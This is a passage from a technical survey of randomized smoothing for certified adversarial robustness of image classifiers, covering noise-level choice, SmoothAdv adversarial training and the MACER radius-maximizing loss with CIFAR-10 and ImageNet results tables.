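The gap between the best and worst class doubles from 26 points at σ = 0.12 to 52 points at σ = 1.00. Cats are the worst class at both noise levels. The ACR peaks at a σ of roughly 0.5 to 1.0 and then declines, although the images that remain correct keep gaining radius. At σ = 3.00, the ratio of the ACR to the average radius of the correct images implies that only about 18% of images are still correct.

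The widening gap fits the theory of shrinking regions but does not confirm it, because nobody measured the shape of the regions. The gap may instead have widened because cats are harder to recognize under noise. Telling a cat from a dog takes finer detail than telling a ship from a horse, and noise destroys fine detail first.

Smoothing a network trained without noise produces a much more extreme imbalance between classes. When Mohapatra and colleagues smoothed such a CIFAR-10 network at σ = 0.25, more than three quarters of the classes had zero accuracy, while the best class had 72%. At σ = 0.5, the best class reached 98% and most of the others stayed at zero. The network was evidently assigning nearly all noisy images to the same class.

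Gaussian training removes most of this imbalance, in part because it enlarges the regions of compact classes, but it can enlarge them too much. Mohapatra and colleagues construct a one-dimensional dataset in which class 1 is always at 0, while class 2 is usually close by at −a but, with probability ε, far away at ka. Heavy noise makes the two nearby clusters overlap almost completely. Class 1 is slightly more common in this overlap because all of its inputs are at 0, so the trained classifier assigns the whole neighborhood to class 1 and misclassifies nearly all of class 2. The proof requires k to exceed e²/ε − 1, so for ε = 0.01, class 2's rare cluster must be more than 700 times as far from 0 as its common one. Real data are unlikely to look like this, so the example shows only that noise in training can create a bias of its own.

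They also tested whether the bias came from using a single noisy copy per image in each training step. At σ = 0.50, accuracy on the worst class was 46% with one copy, 51% with 10, 52% with 25 and 0% with 50. They take this as a sign of a fundamental problem with noise augmentation. However, the number of copies changes only how precisely each step estimates the expected loss, not the expected loss itself. The drop to 0% looks more like a failed training run, and the small gains up to 25 copies probably better reflect the effect of adding copies.

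*Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses* describes a related effect on the training set itself. Gaussian noise spreads each label over the region around its image. If one training image labeled "cat" lies among many labeled "dog", the noisy copies of the dog images can together be denser at the cat image's position than the noisy copies of the cat image. A classifier that fits the noisy data will then predict "dog" there. Every training set therefore has a threshold noise level above which some labelings are impossible to fit.

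On CIFAR-10 this threshold is probably high. Pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.2, so two unrelated images are roughly 16 apart, and 50,000 clouds centered at that distance would outweigh a single cloud only above σ = 3.4. Similar images are closer together, which lowers the threshold, but this overlap probably explains little of the accuracy lost at σ = 0.25 or 0.5. The same paper also reports direct attacks on smoothed networks. Accuracy under attack first rose with the noise level and then fell, so the conservative certificate does not fully explain the decline at high noise.

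### Higher resolution tolerates more noise

Cohen and colleagues argue that smoothing works better as images get larger, although the result about balls seems to imply that it must get worse. They show an ImageNet photograph of a hummingbird at 56 × 56 and at 224 × 224 pixels, both with noise at σ = 0.5, and the bird is easy to recognize only in the larger version. Both the eye and a network can average over neighboring pixels.

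Their proof makes this exact. Take any base classifier f′ for images of k × k pixels, smoothed at noise level σ′. Construct a classifier f for images of 2k × 2k pixels as follows:

1. Replace every 2 × 2 block of pixels with its average, which gives a k × k image.
2. Return the class that f′ gives to this smaller image.

If we smooth f at noise level 2σ′, the average of four independent noise values has standard deviation 2σ′/√4 = σ′. After step 1, f′ therefore receives the same kind of noisy image as at low resolution, and every class gets the same share of the votes. Since p_A is unchanged and the noise level has doubled, the certified radius σ Φ⁻¹(p_A) doubles too.

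This is compatible with the vanishing ball because the class regions of f are not balls. Changes that leave every block average the same have no effect on f, so its regions extend without limit in three quarters of the independent directions. Noise in those directions does not change any votes. The same property probably helps real networks withstand noise at σ = 1.00, since a network that is insensitive to fine pixel-level variation has regions of this shape.

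The published figures are consistent with this. Clean accuracy falls by 30 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 23 on ImageNet as σ rises from 0.25 to 1.00. At radius 1.5, the best ImageNet network certifies 29% of images and the best CIFAR-10 network certifies 14%, even though ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes. Resolution may not be the only cause, because the networks and the amount of training data also differ.

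But a doubled radius is less of a gain than it sounds. Enlarging a low-resolution perturbation by copying each pixel into a 2 × 2 block also doubles its L2 norm, so the doubled radius covers only the same visible change at the higher resolution. Dividing an L2 radius by √d converts it into a guarantee against changing every pixel value by a small amount. An L2 radius of 0.5 covers a change of 2.3 gray levels in every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image, but only a third of a gray level on ImageNet. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) proved in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* that no other noise distribution does much better if the guarantee has to hold for every base classifier. A change of 8 gray levels per pixel, a common benchmark for attacks, has an L2 norm of about 12 on ImageNet. Certifying that radius with the standard budget would require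 noise of at least σ = 3.2.

### Choosing a noise level for a target radius

The p_A that an image needs for a given radius, Φ(r/σ), falls as the noise increases. For r = 1.0 it is 0.977 at σ = 0.5, 0.841 at σ = 1.0 and 0.691 at σ = 2.0. At σ = 0.25 it is 0.99997, which is too high to establish with 100,000 noisy copies. Raising σ lowers the required p_A but also makes any given p_A harder to reach. On CIFAR-10 the two effects cancel out between σ = 0.50 and σ = 1.00, as 22% of images reach 0.977 at the first noise level and 22% reach 0.841 at the second.

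No formula predicts how fast p_A will fall for a given dataset and network, so researchers usually train at several noise levels and plot certified accuracy against radius for each. The best noise level for a target radius is the one with the highest certified accuracy there. On CIFAR-10, the best level is 0.12 at radius 0, 0.25 at radius 0.25, 0.50 at radii 0.5 and 0.75, and 1.00 beyond radius 1.0. On ImageNet, it is 0.25 up to radius 0.5, 0.50 at radii 1.0 and 1.5, and 1.00 from radius 2.0.

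Near the crossing points, the choice of σ makes little difference. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) lists ImageNet results at finer radius steps. In these results, σ = 0.25 leads σ = 0.50 by 50% to 49% at radius 0.5 and trails it by 39% to 42% at radius 0.75. The ImageNet results of Cohen and colleagues cover 500 images, so a three-point lead amounts to 15 images.

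*Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) chooses σ without comparing curves. It sets the sampling ceiling equal to the target radius r and solves for σ, which gives σ = r/3.8 with the standard budget. This is the smallest noise level that can certify the target radius, and it preserves clean accuracy. However, an image reaches the target only if every noisy copy gets the same class. For a target of 0.75, the rule gives σ = 0.20. On CIFAR-10, even σ = 0.25 certifies only 25% of images at that radius, against 32% for σ = 0.50. The rule therefore suits someone who cares mostly about clean accuracy and wants some certificates near the target.

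Papers often report the upper envelope of these curves, the highest accuracy at each radius, as a single row of results, but no single classifier achieves it. On CIFAR-10, the envelope falls from 83% at radius 0 to 14% at radius 1.5, but the classifier that reaches 14% has a clean accuracy of 47%. Hase et al. (2024), in *Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness*, still describe choosing the ideal noise levels for training and smoothing as intractable, so, like Súkeník and colleagues, they vary the noise level from input to input.

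The certified accuracy curves of networks trained at different noise levels usually cross. The network with less noise normally has higher clean accuracy, so its curve starts higher, but it must drop to zero at 3.8 times its σ. If the network with more noise certifies even one image beyond that radius, the curves cross. A training method that certifies more images at large radii but loses clean accuracy may therefore do no better than Gaussian training with a higher σ, especially if the method has a loss weight that makes the same trade at a fixed noise level. It shows a real improvement only if, at some radius, it certifies more images than Gaussian training does at any σ.

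## Adversarial training of the smoothed classifier (2019)

Salman and colleagues introduced SmoothAdv, which trains the base classifier on noisy copies of images that an attack has altered to mislead the smoothed classifier. It uses the same certificate, certification procedure and network architectures as Cohen and colleagues.

Adversarial training was already the most successful empirical defense for ordinary networks, meaning one that withstands known attacks but comes without a proof. At each training step, an attack searches within a distance ρ of the training image, the attack radius, for the perturbation that raises the network's loss the most. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed image. The usual attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly moves the image a short way in the direction that raises the loss fastest. If the image ends up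 farther than ρ from the original, PGD moves it back to the nearest point within that distance. PGD can miss the worst perturbation, so a network that withstands it may still fail against a better attack.

### Two objectives that look alike

SmoothAdv attacks the soft smoothed classifier, because the vote count of the hard one gives no useful gradient. Salman and colleagues found that perturbations that fool the soft version usually fool the hard one too. For an image x with correct class y, the attack looks for the perturbation δ, no longer than ρ, that maximizes

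−log E[ F_y(x + δ + ε) ],

where F_y is the softmax probability of the correct class and E averages over the noise ε. An earlier attack by Cohen and colleagues maximized a similar expression:

E[ −log F_y(x + δ + ε) ].

The first expression is the loss of the averaged prediction, and the second is the average loss of the individual predictions. A made-up case with two classes and only two noisy copies shows how they can disagree. The table gives the probability of the correct class on each copy, without an attack and under two possible perturbations:

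| | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Average probability | −log of the average | Average of −log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.945 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Perturbation A | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.505 | 0.68 | 1.96 |
| Perturbation B | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Perturbation A makes the base classifier badly wrong on copy 1 and doesn't affect copy 2, so the correct class loses one of its two votes and its average probability stays just above one half. Perturbation B makes the base classifier slightly wrong on both copies, so the correct class loses both votes. Only B fools the smoothed classifier, and the first expression is higher for B. The average log loss is twice as high for A. That loss would rise further if A lowered the correct class's probability on copy 1 to 0.0001, although that vote is already lost and the average probability would hardly change.

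The gradients differ in the same way. The average log loss weights each copy's log-loss gradient equally, while SmoothAdv weights it by the copy's share of the total probability. Under perturbation A, that share is 2% for copy 1 and 98% for copy 2. The log-loss gradient is much larger for a misclassified copy. With two classes, the gradient with respect to the network's raw scores is therefore 98 times as large for copy 1 as for copy 2 in the average log loss, but only twice as large in SmoothAdv.

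Cohen and colleagues used their attack, with 20 steps and 1,000 noisy copies per step, to test how tight the certificate was. They acknowledged that the attack's objective was not really the one of interest. Salman and colleagues consider the difference between the two objectives crucial in practice.

### Why training on attacked images raises p_A

Gaussian training barely rewards raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999, although this adds a lot to the certified radius. The reward is much larger when the image is attacked. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the base classifier has a flat boundary, the worst case for the certificate. A perturbation of length 1.0 then lowers a vote share of 0.99 to Φ(2.33 − 2) = 0.63, and a share of 0.999 to Φ(3.09 − 2) = 0.86. The improvement from 0.99 to 0.999 therefore adds 0.32 to log p at the attacked image, compared with only 0.01 at the clean image.

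Training on attacked images therefore still provides a useful signal when the votes at the clean image are almost unanimous. The calculation gives only the direction of the effect, because real networks do not have flat decision boundaries and the training loss uses softmax probabilities instead of votes.

### One training step

For each image in a minibatch, SmoothAdv proceeds as follows:

1. Draw m noise vectors ε₁, …, ε_m from N(0, σ²I).
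2. Starting from the clean image, estimate the gradient of the attack objective by replacing the expectation with an average over these m vectors. This is the plug-in estimate, the gradient of −log((1/m) Σ F_y(x′ + ε_i)) at the current point x′.
3. Move x′ by one step of the attack. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the attack has taken T steps, always with the same m noise vectors.
4. Add the same m vectors to the final point, which gives m noisy copies with the correct label.
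5. Adjust the weights by one step of gradient descent on the cross-entropy of these copies.

With PGD, the step size is 2ρ/T, so the attack can travel up to twice the attack radius, which leaves it some room to move along the edge of the ball. The alternative is DDN (decoupled direction and norm), which searches for the closest misclassified point instead of the worst point within a fixed distance. It starts with a perturbation length of 1, then shortens it by 5% after each step that causes a misclassification and lengthens it by 5% otherwise. With both attacks, Salman and colleagues kept the attack radius at zero for the first epoch and raised it linearly over the first ten.

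They reuse the noise because, they write, this helps to stabilize the attack. With fixed noise, all T steps maximize the same function, which fresh noise would change at every step. Reuse also means the network trains on the same noisy copies that the attack made difficult.

The attack raises the loss of the averaged prediction, while the weight update lowers the average loss of the individual copies, as in Gaussian training. By Jensen's inequality, the update lowers an upper bound on the loss that the attack raises. Each image needs m(T + 1) forward and backward passes instead of one, and later methods tried to avoid this extra computation.

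With m = 1 there is nothing to average, so the two objectives are the same. The attack finds an adversarial point within ρ of a single noisy image, x + ε₁, and the network trains on that point. This is ordinary adversarial training of the base classifier on noisy images. All the ImageNet networks of Salman and colleagues used m = 1, so the choice between the two objectives did not contribute to their gains.

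### A biased gradient and an unbiased one

The plug-in estimate approaches the true gradient as m grows, but it is biased for any finite m, again because of the gap in Jensen's inequality.

Suppose that, under some perturbation, the base classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 on half of all noisy copies and 0.02 on the other half. The true average probability is 0.505, so the true loss is 0.68. A loss estimate from a single copy is either 0.01 or 3.91, which averages to 1.96, the same as the average log loss in the earlier table. The expected estimate is 1.32 with two independent copies and 0.76 with eight. The gradient is biased too, so a small m brings SmoothAdv closer to the objective it was meant to replace.

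Salman and colleagues show this effect by attacking the Gaussian-trained CIFAR-10 networks of Cohen and colleagues with 20 PGD steps. With one noisy copy per step, SmoothAdv fools the smoothed classifier less often than plain PGD, which ignores the noise and attacks the base classifier at the clean image. SmoothAdv gets stronger as the number of copies increases, up to about 128.

An unbiased alternative exists. The logarithm does not change which perturbation is worst, so the attack can minimize the average probability of the correct class directly. Stein's lemma, an identity for Gaussian variables, expresses the gradient of this average without any derivative of the network:

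∇ E[ F_y(x′ + ε) ] = E[ (ε/σ²) F_y(x′ + ε) ].

One can estimate the right-hand side by drawing noise vectors, multiplying each by the probability that the network gives the correct class when that noise is added to the input, and averaging the results. If the probability tends to be higher when the noise points in a certain direction, the average tends to have a component in that direction. The method needs no backward pass, which saves time and memory. It also works with votes in place of probabilities, so it could attack the hard smoothed classifier directly.

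In practice this attack proved weak. Salman and colleagues suspect that the estimate varies too much, and a rough calculation supports them. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, a noise vector has a length of about 28, so ε/σ² has a length of about 111. The gradient of a smoothed probability can't be longer than 0.4/σ, or 0.8. If the network classifies half of 128 noisy copies correctly, the random part of the average still has a length of about 7, almost nine times the gradient's maximum. Reducing it to that maximum would take nearly 10,000 copies per attack step. Backpropagation avoids this problem because each copy supplies the network's exact slope in all 3,072 dimensions. Salman and colleagues used the biased plug-in estimate for all their main results.

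### Certified accuracy on ImageNet and CIFAR-10

Salman and colleagues trained the same architectures as Cohen and colleagues, a 50-layer residual network for ImageNet and a 110-layer one for CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10 they changed the number of training epochs to 150, so the attack is not the only difference between the two training setups.

For each radius, they report the best network they found. The table gives certified accuracy on 500 ImageNet images in percent:

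| Radius | Gaussian | SmoothAdv |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49 | 56 |
| 1.0 | 37 | 45 |
| 1.5 | 29 | 38 |
| 2.0 | 19 | 28 |
| 2.5 | 15 | 26 |
| 3.0 | 12 | 20 |
| 3.5 | 9 | 17 |

For radii up to 3.0, the clean accuracy of the chosen networks is about two points lower than with Gaussian training, and at 3.5 it is nine points lower. A more detailed table in the same paper gives SmoothAdv 43%, 37%, 27% and 25% at radii 1.0 to 2.5, one or two points lower than in the summary.

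The gains on CIFAR-10 are larger:

| Radius | Gaussian | SmoothAdv |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 61 | 73 |
| 0.5 | 43 | 58 |
| 0.75 | 32 | 48 |
| 1.0 | 22 | 38 |
| 1.25 | 17 | 33 |
| 1.5 | 13 | 29 |
| 1.75 | 10 | 24 |
| 2.0 | 7 | 18 |
| 2.25 | 4 | 16 |

This comparison probably overstates SmoothAdv's advantage at the largest radii. In the paper's detailed tables, Gaussian training reaches 12%, 10% and 8% at radii 1.75, 2.0 and 2.25, instead of the 10%, 7% and 4% shown here. Pre-training and unlabeled data raised some of the SmoothAdv figures further, for example to 63% at radius 0.5. These results were the state of the art in 2019. More recent work such as *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) builds its base classifiers by placing a denoising diffusion model in front of a classifier.

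Salman and colleagues also compared SmoothAdv with certified defenses against small changes to every pixel value. An L2 radius of 0.435 covers a change of 2 gray levels in each value of a CIFAR-10 image. Their best network at that radius certified 68.2% of the test images, compared with 63.8% for the best earlier method in their comparison. They chose this network from all those in the paper, some of which used extra data.

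### What the grid contributes

The CIFAR-10 comparison is uneven because Cohen and colleagues trained one network for each of four noise levels, while Salman and colleagues searched a grid of 640 settings (four noise levels, four attack radii, two attacks, five values of T and four values of m). The detailed tables list results for about 350 networks. The 73% at radius 0.25 and the 38% at radius 1.0 come from different networks, and the network that reaches 38% has a clean accuracy of 57%.

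Choosing the best of many networks by their test results also favors networks that scored well by chance. On the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, sampling error is about half a percentage point, so chance cannot explain gains of 15 points. Chance matters more on the 500 ImageNet images, where the error is about two points and the search covered 24 networks. But seven of the eight ImageNet networks with σ = 0.25 certify between 52% and 56% of images at radius 0.5, compared with 49% for Gaussian training, so most of the gain there doesn't depend on which network is chosen.

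Single networks at the same noise level give a fairer comparison. At σ = 0.25, one CIFAR-10 network trained with DDN, ten steps, four noisy copies and an attack radius of 1.0 beats Gaussian training at every radius:

| Training at σ = 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 75 | 60 | 43 | 27 |
| SmoothAdv | 77 | 66 | 57 | 45 |

This network was still picked from many, but its 14-point advantage at radius 0.5 is nearly as large as the headline gain and comes with no loss of clean accuracy. At radii 0.5 and 0.75, it also certifies far more images than Gaussian training does at any noise level. Zhai and colleagues later simplified the comparison by using the released SmoothAdv network with the highest ACR at each noise level.

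In the detailed tables, SmoothAdv also changes which σ works best. Under Gaussian training, the best noise level for a radius is often well above the smallest one that can certify it. With SmoothAdv, the best CIFAR-10 network at every radius in the table uses the smallest of the four noise levels that can certify that radius, meaning the smallest σ for which 3.8σ exceeds it. For radius 0.75, for example, the best level drops from 0.50 to 0.25. Adversarial training brings enough images close to a unanimous vote that light noise suffices, which preserves clean accuracy.

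During certification, the best SmoothAdv networks for CIFAR-10 also abstain less than half as often as networks trained with Gaussian noise. They abstain on about 3%, 6% and 13% of images at σ = 0.25, 0.50 and 1.00, respectively.

The grid also hides a few failed training runs, which ended with a certified accuracy of about 10% at every radius below the ceiling. These networks evidently assign every image the same class, which is correct for one image in ten and does not change when the image is perturbed. At radius 2.25, such a network has a higher certified accuracy than Gaussian training, which reaches 8%, so small differences at very large radii are weak evidence of a classifier's quality.

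### Attacking the base classifier instead

Salman and colleagues compared SmoothAdv with two simpler forms of adversarial training. One uses PGD to attack the base classifier at the clean image and trains on the result without noise. The other adds Gaussian noise to the attacked image before training on it. All three methods were tried with two attack steps and the same four noise levels and four attack radii. SmoothAdv had the highest certified accuracy overall.

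The first alternative never trains the network on noisy images, so it fails much as training on clean images does. The second is a more informative comparison. SmoothAdv used m = 1 here, so both methods attacked the base classifier and differed mainly in where they ran the attack. The second alternative runs PGD at the clean image and finds a direction that is harmful there. The noise then moves the image by about 28 units at σ = 0.5, to a place where that direction may be harmless. SmoothAdv looks for a harmful direction at the noisy image.

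With a single noisy copy, SmoothAdv is a weaker attack on the smoothed classifier than plain PGD but works better for training. Its perturbation fits one draw of the noise, so it does little damage under other draws. Training uses that same draw, so the perturbation is still effective there.

### More noisy copies

Networks trained with more noisy copies tended to have higher certified accuracy. The detailed results show where the gain lies. The following CIFAR-10 networks all used σ = 0.25, two PGD steps and an attack radius of 1.0:

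| Noisy copies (m) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 59 | 53 | 45 |
| 2 | 68 | 61 | 55 | 46 |
| 4 | 72 | 64 | 56 | 46 |
| 8 | 73 | 65 | 56 | 46 |

Clean accuracy rises by nine points, while certified accuracy at radius 0.75 hardly changes. A likely reason is that an attack on one copy is unrealistically strong, because it can tailor the perturbation to a known draw of the noise, which a real attacker cannot predict. With eight copies, one perturbation has to work against all of them, so training may no longer reduce clean accuracy to resist attacks that could not happen. But the experiment does not isolate this effect, because m also sets the number of noisy copies in the weight update, and a network with m = 8 is trained on eight times as many noisy images per step as one with m = 1.

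### A larger attack radius

The attack radius has the strongest influence on the shape of the curve. These CIFAR-10 networks used σ = 0.5, two PGD steps and one noisy copy:

| Certified radius | No attack (Gaussian) | ρ = 0.25 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1.0 | ρ = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65 | 64 | 63 | 57 | 47 |
| 0.25 | 55 | 56 | 55 | 52 | 45 |
| 0.5 | 41 | 46 | 47 | 46 | 41 |
| 0.75 | 32 | 38 | 39 | 41 | 39 |
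| 1.0 | 23 | 30 | 30 | 33 | 35 |
| 1.25 | 15 | 23 | 24 | 28 | 31 |
| 1.5 | 9 | 15 | 19 | 23 | 26 |
| 1.75 | 5 | 10 | 14 | 18 | 23 |

(The paper labels the attack on these networks PGD in one table and DDN in another. PGD fits better, because two DDN steps cannot lengthen a perturbation beyond about 1.1, so an attack radius of 2.0 would have the same effect as one of about 1.1.)

Training with a small attack radius, ρ = 0.25, lowers clean accuracy by only one point and raises certified accuracy at radius 1.0 by seven points. Increasing ρ from 0.25 to 2.0 lowers clean accuracy by another 17 points and raises certified accuracy at radius 1.75 by 13 points. Nearly half of the images that the ρ = 2.0 network classifies correctly have a certified radius of at least 1.75, close to the maximum of 1.9.

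Raising the noise level would also trade clean accuracy for larger radii, but less efficiently. Gaussian training at σ = 1.00 gives the same clean accuracy as the network with ρ = 2.0 (47%), but certifies only 22% at radius 1.0 and 12% at radius 1.75, compared with 35% and 23% for the ρ = 2.0 network. The σ = 1.00 network does better beyond radius 1.9, where the σ = 0.5 network cannot certify anything.

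The images lost at small radii are those the network could barely classify under noise. Sun and colleagues later found the same pattern in other training methods, which raised the ACR but consistently reduced robustness on hard examples.

### Where the guarantee comes from

*Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) repeats a common objection to adversarial training, that it protects only against the kinds of attack anticipated during training. Salman and colleagues agree that SmoothAdv is a heuristic and does not guarantee robustness by itself.

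The objection does not apply to the certified radius, because the theorem of Cohen and colleagues holds for any base classifier, however it was trained. Certification takes place after training and uses no attack. The radius also covers perturbations that PGD would never find.

If the attack used in training is weak, the network has a lower p_A and a smaller radius, but the radius is still valid. Many early defenses relied on gradient masking, as Zhai and colleagues recount. These defenses gave attacks unhelpful gradients, so they appeared robust until someone designed a better attack. A base classifier that learned to mask gradients during SmoothAdv training would not improve certification unless it also classified more noisy copies correctly.

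SmoothAdv training makes the networks more robust, rather than only making their certificates tighter. Salman and colleagues attacked the Gaussian-trained CIFAR-10 networks with 128 noisy copies per step, and accuracy under this attack is an upper bound on those networks' true robust accuracy. The certified accuracy of the SmoothAdv networks is higher than this bound. The certified radius can also exceed the attack radius used in training. The network trained with ρ = 0.25 certifies 10% of the test images at radius 1.75, seven times the maximum length of the adversarial perturbations in its training.

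## Maximizing the certified radius directly (2020)

SmoothAdv enlarges the certified radius indirectly, by training the network to resist attacks. Since the theorem gives a formula for the radius, Zhai and colleagues put that formula into the training loss instead. Their method, MACER (short for "maximizing the certified radius"), uses no attacks. At each step it runs several noisy copies of an image through the network, averages the softmax probabilities, and adjusts the weights to increase the radius computed from these averages.

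### Two ways to fail at a given radius

A smoothed classifier g can fail to certify an image x with correct class y at a target radius r in two ways. It can return the wrong class, or it can return the right class with a radius R(x) below r. The two cases exclude each other, so the error at radius r is a sum:

1{failure at r} = 1{g(x) ≠ y} + 1{g(x) = y and R(x) < r}.

Both terms are either 0 or 1, which gives gradient descent nothing to follow. Zhai and colleagues replace each with a loss that has a usable gradient and is meant to be at least as large as the term itself. For misclassification they use cross-entropy. For a radius that is too small they use a hinge loss, which falls in a straight line as the radius grows and stays at zero beyond a threshold:

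λ · max(r + s − R(x), 0) · 1{g(x) = y}.

Here s is a positive slack. If R(x) is less than r, the maximum exceeds s, so the hinge loss exceeds 1 whenever λ is at least 1/s. Cross-entropy falls slightly short of this threshold of 1, because its loss on a misclassified image is only guaranteed to be at least log 2, about 0.69.

### Why the raw radius fails as a loss

MACER uses the radius of the soft smoothed classifier in its training loss. Subtracting the certified radius itself from the cross-entropy of every image would be simpler, but that radius depends on vote counts, which have no usable gradient.

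The slope of Φ⁻¹ creates another difficulty. The derivative of R = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A) with respect to p_A is σ/φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A)), where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution. It grows without limit as p_A approaches 1:

| p_A | Derivative of the radius |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5σ |
| 0.9 | 5.7σ |
| 0.99 | 38σ |
| 0.999 | 297σ |
| 0.9999 | about 2,500σ |

Zhai and colleagues report that, for this reason, optimizing the soft radius directly leads to exploding gradients. In exact arithmetic, much of the steepness would cancel, because a softmax probability p close to 1 barely changes with the network's raw scores. Its slope is p(1 − p), and at p = 0.999 the product of the two slopes is only about 0.3σ. However, 32-bit arithmetic rounds probabilities within about 3 × 10⁻⁸ of 1 to exactly 1, where Φ⁻¹ is infinite, and the program then multiplies an infinite slope by zero.

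The raw radius also doesn't depend on the correct label. In *Regularized Training and Tight Certification for Randomized Smoothed Classifier with Provable Robustness*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2020) added a radius term to the loss for every image and found training unstable, especially when the term had a large weight. A network that is consistently and confidently wrong has large radii, so it can reach a low loss without learning the task.

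MACER's hinge addresses both problems. It leaves out misclassified images, and it stops rewarding a larger radius at the threshold r + s, which cuts off the steepest part of Φ⁻¹. Zhai and colleagues prove that this bounds the derivative. With their usual settings, however, the threshold is 4σ and the derivative can still reach about 7,500σ before the hinge switches off, so the hinge mainly prevents the derivative from becoming infinite.

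### The loss and one training step

Let ẑ_c be the average softmax probability of class c over the noisy copies of x. MACER measures the lead of the correct class over the strongest wrong class, c*, as

ξ = Φ⁻¹(ẑ_y) − Φ⁻¹(ẑ_c*).

The soft certified radius is σξ/2, and the loss for one image is

−log ẑ_y + (λσ/2) · max(γ − ξ, 0) · 1{ẑ_y is the largest average}.

The method has four hyperparameters besides σ:

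- k is the number of noisy copies per image, 16 on CIFAR-10 and 2 on ImageNet.
- λ is the weight of the hinge. On CIFAR-10 it is 12 at σ = 0.25 and 4 at σ = 0.50.
- γ sets the threshold, which corresponds to a radius of γσ/2. The usual value of 8 puts it at 4σ, just above the 3.8σ that the standard certification budget can certify.
- β is the inverse temperature of the softmax. Zhai and colleagues set it to 16 but apply this large value only to the hinge, because this keeps training stable.

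One training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a minibatch of labeled images and k noise vectors from N(0, σ²I) for each image.
2. Run all the noisy copies through the network and average the k sets of softmax probabilities for each image.
3. Select the images for which the correct class has the highest average.
4. For each selected image, find the strongest wrong class and compute ξ.
5. Average the cross-entropy over the whole minibatch, add the hinge terms of the selected images divided by the minibatch size, and adjust the weights by one step of gradient descent.

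MACER computes its cross-entropy by averaging the predicted probabilities over noisy copies of the input and then taking the log, whereas Gaussian training takes the log for each copy before averaging. MACER therefore trains on an estimate of the soft smoothed classifier's loss, which SmoothAdv uses only for its attack.

The hinge dominates the loss on easy images. For example, if σ = 0.5 and λ = 4, and we ignore the different temperatures of the two terms, an image with average probabilities of 0.90 for the correct class and 0.05 for the strongest wrong class has a cross-entropy of 0.11 and a hinge loss of 5.1. Moving these averages to 0.99 and 0.005 lowers the cross-entropy by 0.10 and the hinge loss by 2.0. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) applies the same hinge in reinforcement learning and reports unstable training when the two losses share one update,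 because their scales differ so much. It instead applies the hinge in a separate small step after the main update.

A misclassified image gets no radius term, only cross-entropy. If it becomes correctly classified, the hinge is added at its maximum value, 8 in this example, and the total loss jumps. The jump doesn't misdirect training, because the 0-or-1 factor has no gradient and both terms favor the correct class. Sun and colleagues point out that using gradients to maximize the ACR would never raise p_A on an image where it is below one half. MACER's hinge has nearly the same limitation.

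### Certified accuracy compared with SmoothAdv

The table shows the CIFAR-10 results of Zhai and colleagues at σ = 0.50, with certified accuracy in percent and the average certified radius in the last row:

| Radius | Gaussian | SmoothAdv | MACER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65 | 50 | 66 |
| 0.25 | 54 | 46 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 41 | 44 | 53 |
| 0.75 | 32 | 40 | 46 |
| 1.0 | 23 | 38 | 38 |
| 1.25 | 15 | 33 | 29 |
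| 1.5 | 9 | 29 | 19 |
| 1.75 | 4 | 23 | 12 |
| ACR | 0.491 | 0.709 | 0.726 |

MACER has higher certified accuracy than Gaussian training at every radius, without losing clean accuracy. It also beats SmoothAdv at radii up to 0.75, but SmoothAdv is better from 1.25. The pattern is the same for the ImageNet networks at σ = 0.50. MACER has a clean accuracy of 64%, compared with 54% for SmoothAdv. The two tie at 43% at radius 1.0, and SmoothAdv leads by 37% to 31% at radius 1.5.

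Much of the contrast comes from the choice of baseline. The SmoothAdv network here is the released one with the highest ACR at σ = 0.50. It had an attack radius of 2.0, a setting that gives up a lot of clean accuracy for large radii. Jeong and Shin (2020), in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, also certified a SmoothAdv network with an attack radius of 1.0, and its curve nearly coincides with MACER's:

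| Training at σ = 0.50 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothAdv, attack radius 1.0 | 64.4 | 49.0 | 33.6 | 21.8 | 0.689 |
| MACER | 64.2 | 49.9 | 34.8 | 20.2 | 0.691 |

(The SmoothAdv figures at this setting are all multiples of 0.2, which suggests that they come from 500 test images, so differences of a point or two mean little.)

MACER's ACR is lower here than in the original paper. Jeong and Shin traced the discrepancy to the official evaluation code, which by default certified 500 consecutive test images. On all 10,000 images, the released MACER networks have a lower ACR than the best SmoothAdv networks at every noise level:

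| σ | SmoothAdv, original comparison | MACER, original comparison | SmoothAdv, full test set | MACER, full test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.538 | 0.556 | 0.544 | 0.531 |
| 0.50 | 0.709 | 0.726 | 0.717 | 0.691 |
| 1.00 | 0.787 | 0.792 | 0.785 | 0.744 |

The paper's own measure therefore does not support the claim that MACER outperforms SmoothAdv on CIFAR-10, but MACER does outperform Gaussian training. On the full test set, MACER's σ = 0.50 network certifies 35% of images at radius 1.0, compared with 22% for the best Gaussian-trained network of Cohen and colleagues at any noise level.

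On MNIST even that advantage is uncertain at high noise. At σ = 1.00, Zhai and colleagues report an ACR of 1.520 for MACER and 1.417 for Gaussian training. When Jeong and Shin trained both methods themselves, MACER reached 1.570 and Gaussian training 1.620, and they had to reduce λ from 16 to 6 to get MACER to train at all. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.00, Zhai and colleagues also had to leave the hinge out until the learning rate had dropped.

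### Training time

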